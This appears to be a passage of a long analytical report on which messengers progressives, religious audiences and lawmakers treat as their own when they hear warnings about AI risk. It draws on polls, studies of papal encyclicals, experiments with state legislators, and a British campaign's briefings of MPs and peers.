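Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, is the most prominent person on the left warning about AI. At the same September assembly, he called for a treaty with China to pause advanced AI. He and Greg Casar, chair of the House progressive caucus, also planned a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. Both are natural in-group messengers for progressives, but a moderate Democrat in a swing district might see them as part of a faction of her party that she votes against in primaries.

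Sanders's allies care about more than catastrophe. An earlier edition of the same guide, Gage's *The AI Factions*, describes "AI populists" whose first concern is who holds power. They see job losses, deepfakes and surveillance both as real harms and as issues that can organise people against concentrated wealth. Teachers' and professors' unions have donated to one of their political committees. To a union member who hears AI discussed this way, a laid-off colleague would seem a much more fitting messenger than a researcher with stock in Anthropic.

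Civil-rights critics have been warning about AI for longer than most, usually about harms other than extinction. Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher who studies bias in AI systems, is the best known. In 2023 she and three co-authors criticised an open letter calling for a pause, because they thought talk of hypothetical future minds drew attention from harm to people now. Gage notes that "safety" means extinction risk to one camp and bias and discrimination to another. A Democrat who trusts Gebru may hear "AI safety" from Amodei as a rival group's slogan, even though Gebru and Amodei both want companies to be more careful.

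Growth-minded Democrats receive less attention, partly because they are less vocal. The investors' network, Leading the Future, has a separate committee for Democrats called Think Big. In November 2026 Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat its side supported, won Florida's 25th district against a Republican backed by a network funded by Anthropic. Such support doesn't make a politician a spokesman for AI companies, but voters in that district couldn't tell from party alone which candidate the AI-safety donors preferred.

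Democratic leaders have been slow to pick a side among these camps. *'Smart Republicans Are Terrified'* (Winsor, 2026) describes Democratic strategists who think a fight with Big Tech would suit the party very well, and leaders who seem reluctant to have it. Until those leaders pick a side, Democrats lack the clear party line that led Cohen's participants to accept or reject a policy, and a persuasive outsider has more room to influence them.

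### Separate brands for separate parties

The people who spend money on AI politics apparently believe that the messenger should match the party. Two networks that disagree about almost everything in AI policy both use separate committees to address Republicans and Democrats. Leading the Future uses American Mission for Republicans and Think Big for Democrats. Public First, which is partly funded by Anthropic and favours stricter rules, uses Defending Our Values for Republicans and Jobs and Democracy for Democrats.

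Separate names also hide the original source from most viewers. If the Ohio voter sees an advertisement from Defending Our Values, he will probably think the messenger is a conservative group. He might judge the same advertisement differently if it carried Anthropic's name, and opponents have good reason to tell him who paid for it.

The election results don't show whether the names helped. By Gage's count, Public First's Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost, but Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that year, so Republicans were losing with or without AI money. All five general-election targets of Guardrails Alliance, the populist committee with union donors, lost, and four of them were Republicans. The fifth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat in Los Angeles, which suggests that opposition to AI money isn't limited to one party. A fair test would have shown voters the same advertisement,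 under the matching name for some and the company's own name for others.

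## Whom do religious audiences hear as one of their own on AI?

The Ohio voter may also hear a warning as a Christian, and the most prominent religious messenger on AI is Pope Leo XIV. On 25 May 2026 he presented his first encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching, titled *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"). In it he calls for robust regulation of AI and asks developers to work for the common good rather than profit, according to Associated Press' *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* (2026). Leo had signalled the subject a year earlier, two days after his election, when he told the cardinals that he had taken his name from Leo XIII, who wrote about the first industrial revolution (Barfield, *Pope’s call to tame AI sets tone for Christian leaders*, 2025).

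Donald Sweeting, a former president of Colorado Christian University, gives a fuller account of Pope Leo's warning in Christian Daily's *Read this before being tempted to dismiss the Pope's AI warning*. Leo writes that humanity must choose between building another Tower of Babel, where people sought power without God, and building something like the Jerusalem that Nehemiah's generation restored together. He argues that AI can imitate some functions of human intelligence and work faster than people, but that it has no body, soul or conscience and can't take responsibility for what it does. He also warns about dangers including the concentration of power in a few companies and states, surveillance, biased hiring, mass job losses, autonomous weapons and children's digital habits.

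Sweeting's summary doesn't mention extinction or an AI that escapes human control. *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a Vatican note on AI published sixteen months earlier, acknowledges that some AI researchers see an existential risk in autonomous weapons and says the danger deserves serious attention.

### Who sees the pope as one of "us"

Leo is plainly in-group for practising Catholics when religion is the subject. For other listeners, it depends on whom they compare him with. A Baptist thinking about the differences between churches will see Leo as a Catholic, but might see him as a fellow Christian when Leo is arguing with a technology billionaire. Leo is also the first pope born in the United States, so Americans of any faith could see him as a compatriot.

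A poll published a few weeks before the encyclical measured how many people liked Pope Leo, not whether they heard him as one of their own on AI. According to ABC News (2026), 41% of Americans viewed him favourably, 16% viewed him unfavourably and 43% had no opinion. Among Catholics, the figures were 61%, 14% and 25%. His net rating was lower than those of the previous three popes at the start of their papacies, which may partly reflect how many people had no opinion. Of those who had one, 72% of Americans and 81% of Catholics were favourable.

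In the same poll, 41% of weekly worshippers of all faiths viewed Leo favourably, compared with 48% of people who attend less often (National Catholic Reporter, 2026). That may be because the weekly worshippers include many conservative Protestants. Party matters among Catholics too. President Trump criticised Leo that spring, and the left-leaning site AlterNet reported in *More Republican Catholics choose Trump over the Pope* (2026) that 68% of Catholic Democrats thought that Trump had been too critical of the pope but that the pope hadn't been too critical of Trump. It found Catholic Republicans more inclined to side with Trump.

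Leo also has supporters outside his Church. Three months after the encyclical came out, McLellan's *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical* (2026) described its growing following among tech leaders and policymakers. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the encyclical's presentation, according to the American bishops' conference (USCCB, *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, 2026). His presence might have made Anthropic look better to Catholics, or made the pope look like a partner of the industry to people who distrust the industry.

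In January 2023, representatives of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel and of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, a Muslim organisation, signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a pledge the Vatican had launched in 2020. Jews and Muslims who heard about it would have had one of their own to listen to on AI, but the pledge is about making AI transparent, fair and reliable, and doesn't address catastrophe.

### Protestants who recommend a pope

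Sweeting, an evangelical Protestant, wrote his article for readers who might dismiss the encyclical because the pope wrote it. He tells them, "I do not recognize the magisterial authority of the pope," and then asks them to listen anyway. He makes his case partly by contrasting the pope with people in Big Tech who look to machines for salvation, which puts the pope and an evangelical reader on the same side.

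Sweeting also admits Leo makes this hard for conservatives. The pope rejects free-market absolutism, calls just-war theory outdated and wants "adequate regulatory tools". A Wall Street Journal editorial had suggested Leo was following the left. Sweeting replies that oversight may simply be prudent, because some AI leaders admit they don't fully understand their own systems. He takes his facts about AI from the people who build it and his reasons for caring from scripture. An evangelical who would scroll past Coxon's post might accept much of it from Sweeting.

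In *All Christians Should Listen to Pope Leo on AI* (Moore, 2026), Russell Moore, who once ran the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, called Pope Leo's encyclical "a protest this Protestant can gladly join" against a "tech-bro utopia". But Moore is a well-known critic of Trump and left the Southern Baptists in 2021, so a Baptist who supports Trump may not count him as an insider.

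Evangelical leaders had appealed to the pope's authority before. In May 2025, Barfield reports, a group of them published an open letter to Trump that cited Leo and called for an "AI revolution accelerating responsibly". They warned of danger but also supported the revolution, and that message is easier to give Trump than a call to slow AI down.

In Britain, the newspaper Evangelicals Now asked Christian scientists and ministers about the risk of human extinction from AI after the September warnings, and they were mostly unconvinced. Its article *AI takeover* quotes Gavin Merrifield, who leads Christians in Science, as "a little cynical" about companies that become cautious just as their share prices look shaky. John Wyatt of the AI Christian Partnership thought that extinction "seems overblown", but that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems. The materials scientist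 David Watts called the inevitability of superintelligence a myth based on a materialist worldview.

These men are nearly ideal messengers for evangelical readers, since they share those readers' faith and most of them are scientists. But they told evangelicals to worry less about extinction, whereas campaigners who look for in-group messengers tend to assume that the messengers will agree with them.

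### What Baptists have resolved

Baptists have also issued their own statements on AI. In 2023, delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, called for "the utmost care and discernment" in developing and using AI (Baptist Standard, *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies*). Southern Baptist leaders issued another statement in June 2026, but it was meant to guide pastors in using AI in their ministry (Waggoner, 2026, *Lifeway, SBC Leaders Respond to Research Findings*).

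Alabama Baptists came closer to the researchers' concerns on 17 and 18 November 2026, when delegates to their state convention adopted a resolution on AI. They adopted it unchanged, according to The Alabama Baptist's *Pastoral support, AI concerns among 4 resolutions* (2026). Yaffee's *‘No machine bears the image of God’* (2026) quotes it at length. The delegates urged elected leaders, together with AI developers, to keep the speed of development from hindering people's ability to "understand, test, and govern" these systems.

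The Alabama Baptists' demand is close to what AI companies' employees had written in *Pacing the Frontier* four months earlier. The fictional pastor in Georgia might never act on a petition from Anthropic's staff, but he could accept a similar demand from Baptists in the next state. The resolution isn't binding, even in Alabama, because Baptist churches govern themselves. But it gives Baptists there a shared position on the pace of AI, so reminding an Alabama churchgoer that he is a Baptist might influence his view on that question. There is still no Baptist position on extinction.

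The delegates also asked officials who work on protecting minors and vulnerable people from AI to consult "Alabama Baptist pastors, parents, and theologians". This list, which includes no AI researchers, is unusually direct evidence of whom a religious audience regards as its own on AI. The delegates praised Alabama's governor, attorney general and legislature, all Republican, for what they had already done, so they were not setting their church against their party.

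### Dignity, idols and the end of the world

Coxon fears that AI will kill everybody. Moore wrote that "the very meaning of the soul" is at stake. Someone can share Moore's fear while thinking that AI will always do as it is told, because the harm Moore has in mind comes from how people use AI and what they start to believe about themselves.

Idolatry is a similar fear. *Antiqua et nova* warned that AI could prove more seductive than older idols because it at least seems to speak. In a survey by Barna, a firm that studies American Christianity, 65% of practising Christians and 79% of pastors were concerned about AI beginning to act as a replacement for God, and 73% of practising Christians were concerned that people would lose their faith because of it. More practising Christians than pastors were concerned about AI replacing pastors (72% to 63%).

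A pastor preaching on this could leave his congregation more worried about AI without changing anyone's mind about loss of control. The Tower of Babel might connect the two fears, since it is about people who build something beyond their place. Leo and Sweeting use it, as do two of the ministers in Evangelicals Now, David Wilkinson and the Baptist Mike Jackson. But the story is a warning about human pride, so a listener could conclude that the remedy is humility rather than a treaty.

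Beliefs about God's plan can also weaken a warning. The Alabama delegates affirmed that AI is "not to be feared as a competitor to God's sovereignty". They may have meant only that believers should stay calm, but a pastor could quote the line to anyone who says machines might take over the world. People who see a catastrophe as foretold also have less reason to try to prevent it. In a 2014 survey by the Public Religion Research Institute, 77% of white evangelical Protestants attributed the severity of recent natural disasters to the biblical end times, and 49% attributed it to climate change. Among all Americans, 49% attributed it to the end times and 62% to climate change.

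The investor Peter Thiel, a self-described Christian, uses beliefs about the end times to argue against slowing technology down. He has suggested that the antichrist, the deceiver whom many Christians expect before the end of the world, would win power by promising safety from disasters such as runaway AI. At a private lecture in Cambridge, Thiel speculated about who the antichrist might be and warned of the pope aligning himself with an American president who opposes progress, according to TORCH, a humanities centre at Oxford. A Christian who agrees with Thiel would find a researcher who asks for a worldwide agreement on AI more alarming than the AI itself.

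### When the pope and the party disagreed

Catholics faced a similar conflict over climate change in 2015. That June, Pope Francis published *Laudato si'*, an encyclical that cited the scientific consensus on climate change and called action a moral duty. Just beforehand, 62% of Catholic Democrats and 24% of Catholic Republicans believed that humans were causing climate change. Catholic Republicans who heard about the encyclical faced a disagreement between their pope and their party.

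Li, Hilgard and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?*, studied how people resolved this. Their interviewers telephoned 1,381 Americans in the week before the encyclical came out and another 1,374 in the two weeks after. These included 711 extra Catholics, so that there were enough to analyse separately. Because the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to hear about the encyclical, they compared the 851 people who had heard about it, or about the plan for it, with the 1,904 who hadn't.

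Liberals who had heard about the encyclical were more concerned about climate change than liberals who hadn't, while conservatives who had heard were less concerned than conservatives who hadn't. The gap between left and right was therefore wider among people who had heard, but the difference was small, with a standardised coefficient of −0.11, where zero would mean no difference. The pattern was about the same among Catholics as among everyone else.

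Being Catholic made more of a difference to how people judged the pope. Catholics found Francis more credible on climate change than non-Catholics did, but conservative Catholics who knew of the encyclical rated him lower than conservative Catholics who didn't. Some Republican politicians had shown them how to discount the pope's views on climate without leaving the Church. Jeb Bush, a Catholic running for president, said he didn't get his economic policy from the pope, and Rick Santorum thought it better to leave science to scientists. A conservative Catholic could keep both identities by deciding that climate was outside the pope's authority, just as the Georgia pastor trusts his cardiologist about his heart but not about baptism.

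People who follow politics closely are more likely both to hear about an encyclical and to hold strong views already, which could explain the whole pattern. Li and colleagues therefore looked at 602 people who answered before the encyclical and agreed to answer again afterwards. Of these, 175 first heard of it between the two interviews, and their views on climate change did not become significantly more polarised. Concern about the climate barely changed overall. The evidence for a change in how people judged Francis was stronger, though conservative Catholics seemed less willing than other conservatives to rate him lower.

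Landrum, Lull and colleagues (2017), in *Processing the papal encyclical through perceptual filters*, analysed the same 602 people, so the two studies don't count as independent evidence. They found that knowing about the encyclical had no direct effect on how serious people thought climate change was. It had an indirect effect, because people who knew about it tended to find the pope more credible on climate change, and people who found him credible were more concerned. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope's encyclical boosted his credibility on climate change, especially among liberals* (2017), liberals accounted for most of the rise in credibility. Landrum said that the pope had "excited his base". The indirect effect is hard to interpret, because people may find a pope credible on climate change when he says what they already believe.

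In-group status alone did not make Catholics the most responsive to Pope Francis's climate encyclical. Catholics who knew of it gave him no more credibility on climate change's threat to the poor than Catholics who didn't, while non-Catholics who knew of it gave him more than those who didn't.

Other researchers have found a larger role for the pope. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020), in *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States?*, also used interviews from before and after the encyclical, and concluded that it persuaded Catholics by changing both their beliefs about the facts and their moral judgment. In a 2020 review, Landrum and a co-author found signs of a small, possibly temporary, overall rise in concern, and strong evidence that conservatives responded less than others.

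### Is AI like the climate in 2015?

Catholic Democrats and Republicans were already 38 points apart on climate change before Pope Francis published his encyclical on it. In AIPI's June poll, the parties were only 5 points apart on losing control of AI. A Republican Catholic therefore has much less reason to resist Pope Leo when he says AI is dangerous than he had to resist Francis on climate change.

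He has more reason to resist Leo's calls for regulation, because the parties are much further apart on that issue. If 2015 is any guide, some conservative Catholics will decide that Leo is right about human dignity but lacks the expertise to judge policy. Sweeting spent several paragraphs trying to prevent that reaction among evangelicals.

Party leaders could also widen the gap. Bush and Santorum disagreed with Francis only about his competence, whereas Trump has quarrelled with Leo himself, and some of the investors who want AI left alone have joined in. Marc Andreessen mocked one of Leo's statements about AI with a meme, then deleted it after a backlash. Republican Catholics may see the encyclical as part of a fight between their pope and their president. The 2015 surveys found that religious standing barely changed opinion even without such a fight, so *Magnifica Humanitas* alone probably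 changed few minds about AI.

### The pastor down the road

Many Catholics never hear a pope's message from their own priest. In July 2015, a NORC survey found that 40% of American Catholics had heard of *Laudato si'*, the pope's encyclical on the environment. Only 23% of those, or about one Catholic in eleven, had heard about it at Mass. The environment is still not a common subject for sermons. Pew Research Center's *What Political Issues Do Americans Hear About in Church?* (2026) reports that, of 1,391 regular worshippers surveyed in April 2026, 35% had heard their clergy speak out about abortion in the past few months and 24% about the environment. AI wasn't among the seven subjects the survey covered.

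When clergy do speak, they have an advantage over most national figures, because many of their listeners don't know which party they favour. In Pew Research Center (2026), 44% of the worshippers weren't sure which party their clergy favoured, 27% thought they were a mix, 19% said mostly Republicans and 8% said mostly Democrats. The figures were almost the same in 2019. A listener who doesn't know his pastor's party can't use it to dismiss him, though a sermon in favour of regulation might lead him to guess it.

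One in three practising Christians would like their pastor's guidance on AI, according to Barna, which also found that practising Christians use AI more than pastors do. Pastors and churchgoers both have mixed feelings about AI, according to a Lifeway Research survey reported in Christianity Today's *Young, Educated, and Urban Pastors Are Most Likely to Use AI* (2026). These surveys mostly cover prayer, sermons and spiritual advice, so those who want guidance may want to know whether it is all right to ask a chatbot about the Bible.

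The Washington Times (2026) reported a Barna finding that 24% of pastors use AI to write or edit sermons, twice the share in 2024, and that 71% have some hesitation about AI. A pastor who uses AI every week can describe its temptations from experience. But if he warns his congregation about AI and they find out that it helped him write the warning, they may doubt that the sermon was his own.

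## Whom do lawmakers and their staff treat as one of their own?

Members of the House of Lords call a colleague from their own party "my noble friend" and anyone else "the noble Lord" or "the noble Baroness". The custom makes party the obvious in-group, but lawmakers also belong to a chamber, sit on committees, represent a place and serve a country, and each of these gives them different people they could count as "us".

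### Party, chamber, committee, constituency, nation

The member of parliament who saw Coxon's post would listen as a party member if her whip raised the subject. If the warning came from an opponent she had sat beside on late nights for ten years, she might listen as a member of the Commons. She would see herself as a local representative if a man in her town wrote to say he had lost his job to AI, and as British if an American company refused to answer a minister's questions.

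A lawmaker's own past matters too. Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, studied the legislature of an unnamed Southern state. Veterans held a quarter of the seats in the lower house but sponsored 30 of its 43 bills on veterans' affairs. Members with more veterans in their districts also backed more of these bills. Zelizer notes that ideology might explain some of this.

Few lawmakers have a similar connection to AI. A Rutgers (2024) note on a research project about state legislators cites earlier findings that those with scientific training often become trusted sources for their colleagues. Such a member could be an insider both as a fellow politician and as someone who can follow what the researchers are saying.

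Committees work in a similar way. Fong (2020), in *Expertise, Networks, and Influence in Congress*, studied members who joined a committee mid-session, usually because someone had died, resigned or moved. Colleagues who often cosponsored a member's bills then began voting with that member more on the committee's subjects. In an interview for *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (Grossmann, 2022), Fong put the change at about four extra votes per session. That is small, but these colleagues already agreed on 73% of votes, so they had little room to agree more.

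Fong attributes the change to expertise, since the new committee member had learned something the others hadn't. But he measured the effect among people who already liked that member's bills. A representative who doesn't know what to think about AI may therefore wait to see what an ally on the relevant committee decides.

### Whom state legislators said they would listen to

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) asked American state legislators whom they would listen to on AI. The researchers emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states had answered by early 2022. Each office ranked seven kinds of stakeholder: private companies, academics and think tanks, members of the public, advocacy groups, the media, the federal government, and international bodies such as the United Nations.

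Republicans ranked private companies one standard deviation higher than Democrats did, the largest difference between the parties. Republicans also gave more weight to members of the public, while Democrats gave more to international bodies. The parties agreed most closely on academics. On AI policy in general, Democrats ranked academics second on average and Republicans ranked them third. Both parties ranked them second on ethical and social questions and third on security and economic competitiveness.

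The list didn't include fellow legislators or party leaders, so the offices were ranking only outsiders. A legislator could rank professors second and still see them as outsiders, as the Georgia pastor sees his cardiologist.

Only about 2% of the legislators replied, and 65% of them were Republicans, compared with 54% of all state legislators. The sample of roughly 84 Republicans and 43 Democrats is too small to show that the parties agree about academics. Two of the three researchers had already emailed legislators about AI for another study, so those who answered were probably more interested in the subject than most. Jacobson and colleagues counted offices, so aides may have filled in some of the answers.

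The answers also predate OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. State bills at the time dealt with things like hiring software and police cameras, and no one asked these offices whom they would believe about losing control of AI.

### Two bills in Colorado and one in Idaho

Jacobson and colleagues also studied how AI bills became law. In 2021 Colorado's legislature debated a bill requiring insurers to test their pricing systems for unfair discrimination. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for large exemptions, and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the bill passed on party lines.

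A year later the same legislature considered a bill to stop police and public schools from acquiring more facial recognition tools until the state had worked out rules for them. All six academics who gave evidence supported it. The two witnesses against it came from a security industry association and from Clearview AI, which makes facial recognition software. This bill passed with some Republican votes, including those of several vocal opponents of the insurance bill.

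Jacobson and colleagues think that academics can help the parties work together, but the two bills differed in too many other ways to show it. Racial discrimination dominated the insurance debate but was only one of several issues in the facial recognition debate. The insurance bill regulated private business, while the facial recognition bill mostly restrained government, which is easier for a Republican to support. The state's association of police chiefs also backed a pause. The researchers looked only at bills that passed, and academics may have testified for many others that failed.

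The hearings may be better evidence about companies than about academics. Republican legislators sided with insurers and chambers of commerce in 2021, but a year later they didn't unite behind Clearview, which was founded in 2017 and new to lobbying.

In Idaho in 2019, a Republican-dominated legislature voted unanimously to require transparency in the software that estimates how risky it is to release a defendant before trial. Courts can use such software to release people without bail, which threatens the companies that insure bail. Their trade group, the American Bail Coalition, helped draft the bill, and the group's director testified for it. He told lawmakers they could leave racial bias to academics but should insist on transparency.

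When Republican legislators say they listen to private companies, they may mean firms they have dealt with for years. This would fit the July dial tests, in which a warning attributed to Musk, Altman and Amodei failed with conservatives. An Idaho Republican might give little attention to the head of Anthropic but a great deal to a local hospital or insurer that says AI agents have got into its systems. This is a guess based on three bills, none of which was about catastrophe.

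### The same think tank, different emails

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email every state legislator in the country about AI, reaching more than 7,300 offices (*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, 2023). Some offices received a story, such as the one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition match. Others received neutral facts with a fact sheet, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The researchers recorded who clicked on the material and who signed up for or attended a webinar.

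Stories raised engagement by 30% compared with the control group, and expert information did just as well. That increase is relative, so it could mean a rise from 10% of offices to 13%. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about the economy in both parties. Legislators in states that hadn't passed a law on AI were more likely to respond.

Every email came from the same think tank, so the experiment compared messages but not senders. A professor, a police officer or a fellow legislator might have done better or worse with the same story. The experiment does show that an outside organisation can get some attention by email, though a click is a much smaller step than supporting a bill.

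### An intern for the Veterans Caucus

Zelizer's experiments come closer to testing whether the messenger matters, though they concerned veterans' affairs, not AI. In 2015, as a doctoral student, he became an unpaid intern for the Southern legislature's Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group of members interested in the issue. For each of 76 members, he picked four of sixteen veterans' bills at random, then spent about 15 minutes going through one-page reports on those bills with the member. One bill would have stopped military training courses from using up students' scholarships.

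All 76 members agreed to meet him, even though he had no vote and, by his own account, worked at a child's desk. Members cosponsored, or publicly added their names to, 13.5% of the bills he had briefed them on and 8.1% of the others.

The briefings had little effect on members who rarely backed the sponsor's other bills. Among members with an average record of backing that sponsor, 10.7% of those briefed signed up, compared with 5.1% of the rest. Each report displayed the sponsors' names prominently, so a member may have treated the sponsor as the messenger and the intern as someone explaining the details. Zelizer is cautious about this result because he randomly assigned the briefings but not how much members liked the sponsor.

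One of the sixteen bills had a serious drafting error, and members the intern had briefed were about 17 percentage points less likely to vote for it than those he hadn't. This suggests that members took in the content and didn't simply back whatever he described, though the evidence is one bill that Zelizer picked out afterwards.

When Zelizer returned in 2016, some members heard about bills from the caucus's staffer and others from a new messenger, an advocate for a veterans' interest group. After adjusting for differences between members and between bills, his supplement to *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2018) estimates that the staffer raised cosponsorship by 4.4 points and the advocate by 0.7.

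That result would make sense if lawmakers listen more to insiders than to outsiders. But each estimate has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The staffer and the advocate were also different people, and one may have been better at explaining bills. If the gap is real, a temporary job with a bipartisan caucus was enough to make a graduate student an insider. That would be good news for AI researchers, since several could do the same.

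### The lawmaker in the next office

Most members of this legislature shared a suite of offices, with their assistants in a common room outside. They could largely choose whom to share with, and no one in the study shared with a member of the other party. Zelizer used this to test whether briefing one member would influence the other. He combined the 2015 and 2016 experiments, leaving out members who had an office to themselves:

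| Who was briefed on the bill | Rise in cosponsorship | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The member only | 4.5 points | 1.9 |
| The officemate only | 3.5 points | 1.6 |
| Both | 11.8 points | 2.9 |

Members with no briefing and no briefed officemate cosponsored about 10% of the bills. Having a briefed officemate was nearly as effective as being briefed. *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow* (Zelizer, 2019) puts this second-hand effect at 80% of the direct one, though Zelizer later told Grossmann that it was about 60%. The briefings began to show results within weeks, while the second-hand effect came later in the session. The second-hand effect was 8.6 points for bills that reached a vote of the full house and close to zero for bills that died in committee. Members seem to have looked to their friends when they had to decide.

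The second-hand effect may be less solid than the table suggests. In the supplement's separate analysis of the 2015 experiment, the estimated effect of having only the officemate briefed is exactly zero, with a standard error of 1.9. Most of the evidence for copying therefore comes from 2016. Zelizer also mentions two earlier studies that found little copying, one of which used the random assignment of office space in Congress. Perhaps members copy their friends but not colleagues who just happen to have offices nearby.

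Officemates were friends from the same party, often from neighbouring districts, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. Zelizer's work with another bipartisan caucus, whose members were all in their first term, whatever their party, suggests that party isn't always the boundary. He randomly chose some of the members' bills for discussion at caucus meetings and found signs that discussion made support for a bill less partisan, though only nine members took part.

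Staff may have helped pass information between officemates. Zelizer told Grossmann that office life took place in the shared room, where the assistants talked all day. A member who copied her officemate might have been hearing from her own assistant, who had heard from the officemate's assistant.

These bills were popular and dealt with a subject that divides almost no one. Zelizer expects less copying on contested issues, where members already know more. Warnings about AI catastrophe are now well known but still technical, so it is hard to say which kind of issue they resemble. A member who has read the headlines but can't judge the claim might still want to know what a friend thinks.

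### 140 briefings in Britain

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has tried to persuade British lawmakers one at a time. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 introductory briefings that García Martínez gave between September 2024 and February 2026. She met lawmakers in 126 of them and only their staff in the other 14. About four in ten of the lawmakers were members of the Commons, a third were peers, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures.

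ControlAI asked lawmakers to support a statement that calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems and cites Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads on the risk of extinction. Staffers and members of parliament told the group early on that nobody would sign a statement that used the word "extinction". More than 100 lawmakers had signed by February 2026.

García Martínez expected meetings with Labour and Conservative lawmakers to feel quite different. She found that party mattered less than other things, such as whether the lawmaker had studied computer science, had worked on problems like climate change that require international cooperation, or had a child who worked in technology. Seniority also sometimes mattered more than party.

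This evidence is about how the meetings went, and she doesn't give the share of each party that signed. Lawmakers who accept a meeting with strangers about superintelligence may also be less partisan about it than those who don't reply. The evidence does fit surveys of voters, in which the parties differ little on whether AI is dangerous. A stronger test would come if one party's leaders turned against the idea.

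García Martínez says the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to get, because signing felt risky and nobody else had done it. Support then grew steadily with each round of briefings. After 40 to 50 lawmakers had signed, she says, it spread more easily, as supporters introduced the group to colleagues and lawmakers saw people they trusted getting involved.

This is close to what Zelizer found in shared offices, but unlike ControlAI's briefings, his were randomised. García Martínez herself names two outside causes that could have helped. Harms such as sexualised deepfakes had become hard to ignore, and AI was advancing quickly enough for lawmakers to see it in daily life. The team was also getting better at explaining the problem. Members may also be more willing to sign once 50 others have because signing is then safer, even if they are no more convinced.

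In an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, recruited over sixteen months by about three staff who started with no contacts in parliament. The two writers conclude that this is among the fastest recruitment in recent British politics. They disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found, and that ControlAI commented on a draft.

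Of ControlAI's 125 signatories, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 were members of the Commons. The People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 members of the Commons in about twelve months, but it had large advantages, including a sympathetic press and Boris Johnson's support within ten days of its launch. ControlAI did impressively for an unfamiliar cause, but it did not clearly sign up lawmakers faster.

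The assessment suggests that emails from the public explain few of the signatures. ControlAI's supporters in Britain sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, but the assessment estimates that these directly produced only five to ten signatures. It also reports that about half of the briefed lawmakers who weren't already supporters signed. If that rate held for García Martínez's 140 introductory briefings, about 70 signatures came from briefings. About 30 of the first 100 would then have come from elsewhere, and emails would account for at most about a third of those. Colleagues or the news could have brought in many of the rest.

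The total doesn't show support accelerating. The campaign passed 100 supporters around December 2025, about a year after it started, an average of roughly eight a month. It added at most 25 in the next four and a half months, or five or six a month. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, still gave the number as "more than 125" on 30 July 2026. Growth may have sped up between 50 and 100 supporters and slowed later, perhaps because the group had turned to debates and legislation or had already reached the most receptive lawmakers.

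By then the campaign's public face was Luciana Berger. She is a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, so she belongs to both houses' networks in a way that no AI researcher does. She began her argument to Ahmed with Britain's complete reliance on American and Chinese models, then moved on to existential risk. A lawmaker who dislikes talk of extinction could agree with her first point and keep listening.

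### The head of MI5 in the House of Lords

On 16 October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the director-general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, mentioned "potential future risks from non-human, autonomous AI systems" in his annual speech on threats. The House of Lords Library quotes the passage at length. McCallum said he was choosing his words carefully because of the risk of hype, wasn't forecasting Hollywood scenarios, and was on the whole a technology optimist. But he thought it would be "reckless" to ignore the potential for harm. The Independent (2025) reported that British spies had begun work on the problem.

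With British lawmakers, McCallum has advantages that Coxon lacks. He works for the same state as they do and serves governments of either party. They expect the head of MI5 to talk about terrorists and hostile states, so it is more striking when he talks about AI. He also has no AI product to sell, though a sceptic could say that security services get bigger budgets when there are more threats.

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, quoted the MI5 head's speech in the question he put to the government for debate on 8 January 2026. Five of the thirteen speakers mentioned the MI5 warning: Fairfax, two other Conservatives, the unaffiliated Baroness Foster, and Lord Leong, who answered for the Labour government (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Baroness Harding, one of the Conservatives, spoke of fears "expressed by the head of MI5 no less".

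Six speakers cited particular AI scientists or company leaders, so these outsiders were cited at least as often as the spy chief. Lord Goldsmith listed Altman, Musk and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and said that such people could not be called Luddites. Baroness Cass, a crossbencher who belongs to no party, quoted a co-founder of Anthropic and concluded, "If the AI executives are worried, I am worried". To her, the executives' position in the industry made their warning more believable, but some voters might find it less believable for the same reason.

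Fairfax and Leong both cited McCallum, a trusted official, but they still disagreed about what to do. Fairfax went on to talk about the film *Ex Machina*, in which an AI outwits the people who try to keep it locked up, and asked for an international ban on superintelligence. Leong stressed that the warning wasn't about "panic or science fiction scenarios" and used it to support the government's existing work on testing models. He did not promise a ban.

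ControlAI was also involved. Fairfax openly thanked the group for helping him prepare his speech, and the Labour peer Baroness Ritchie credited its briefings for her understanding that no technical solution was in sight. A peer who heard them would have taken the warning from a colleague, and perhaps from MI5, even though campaigners had helped put it together. Because peers choose which debates to speak in, the debate shows whom worried lawmakers quote, but not whether McCallum made anyone worried.

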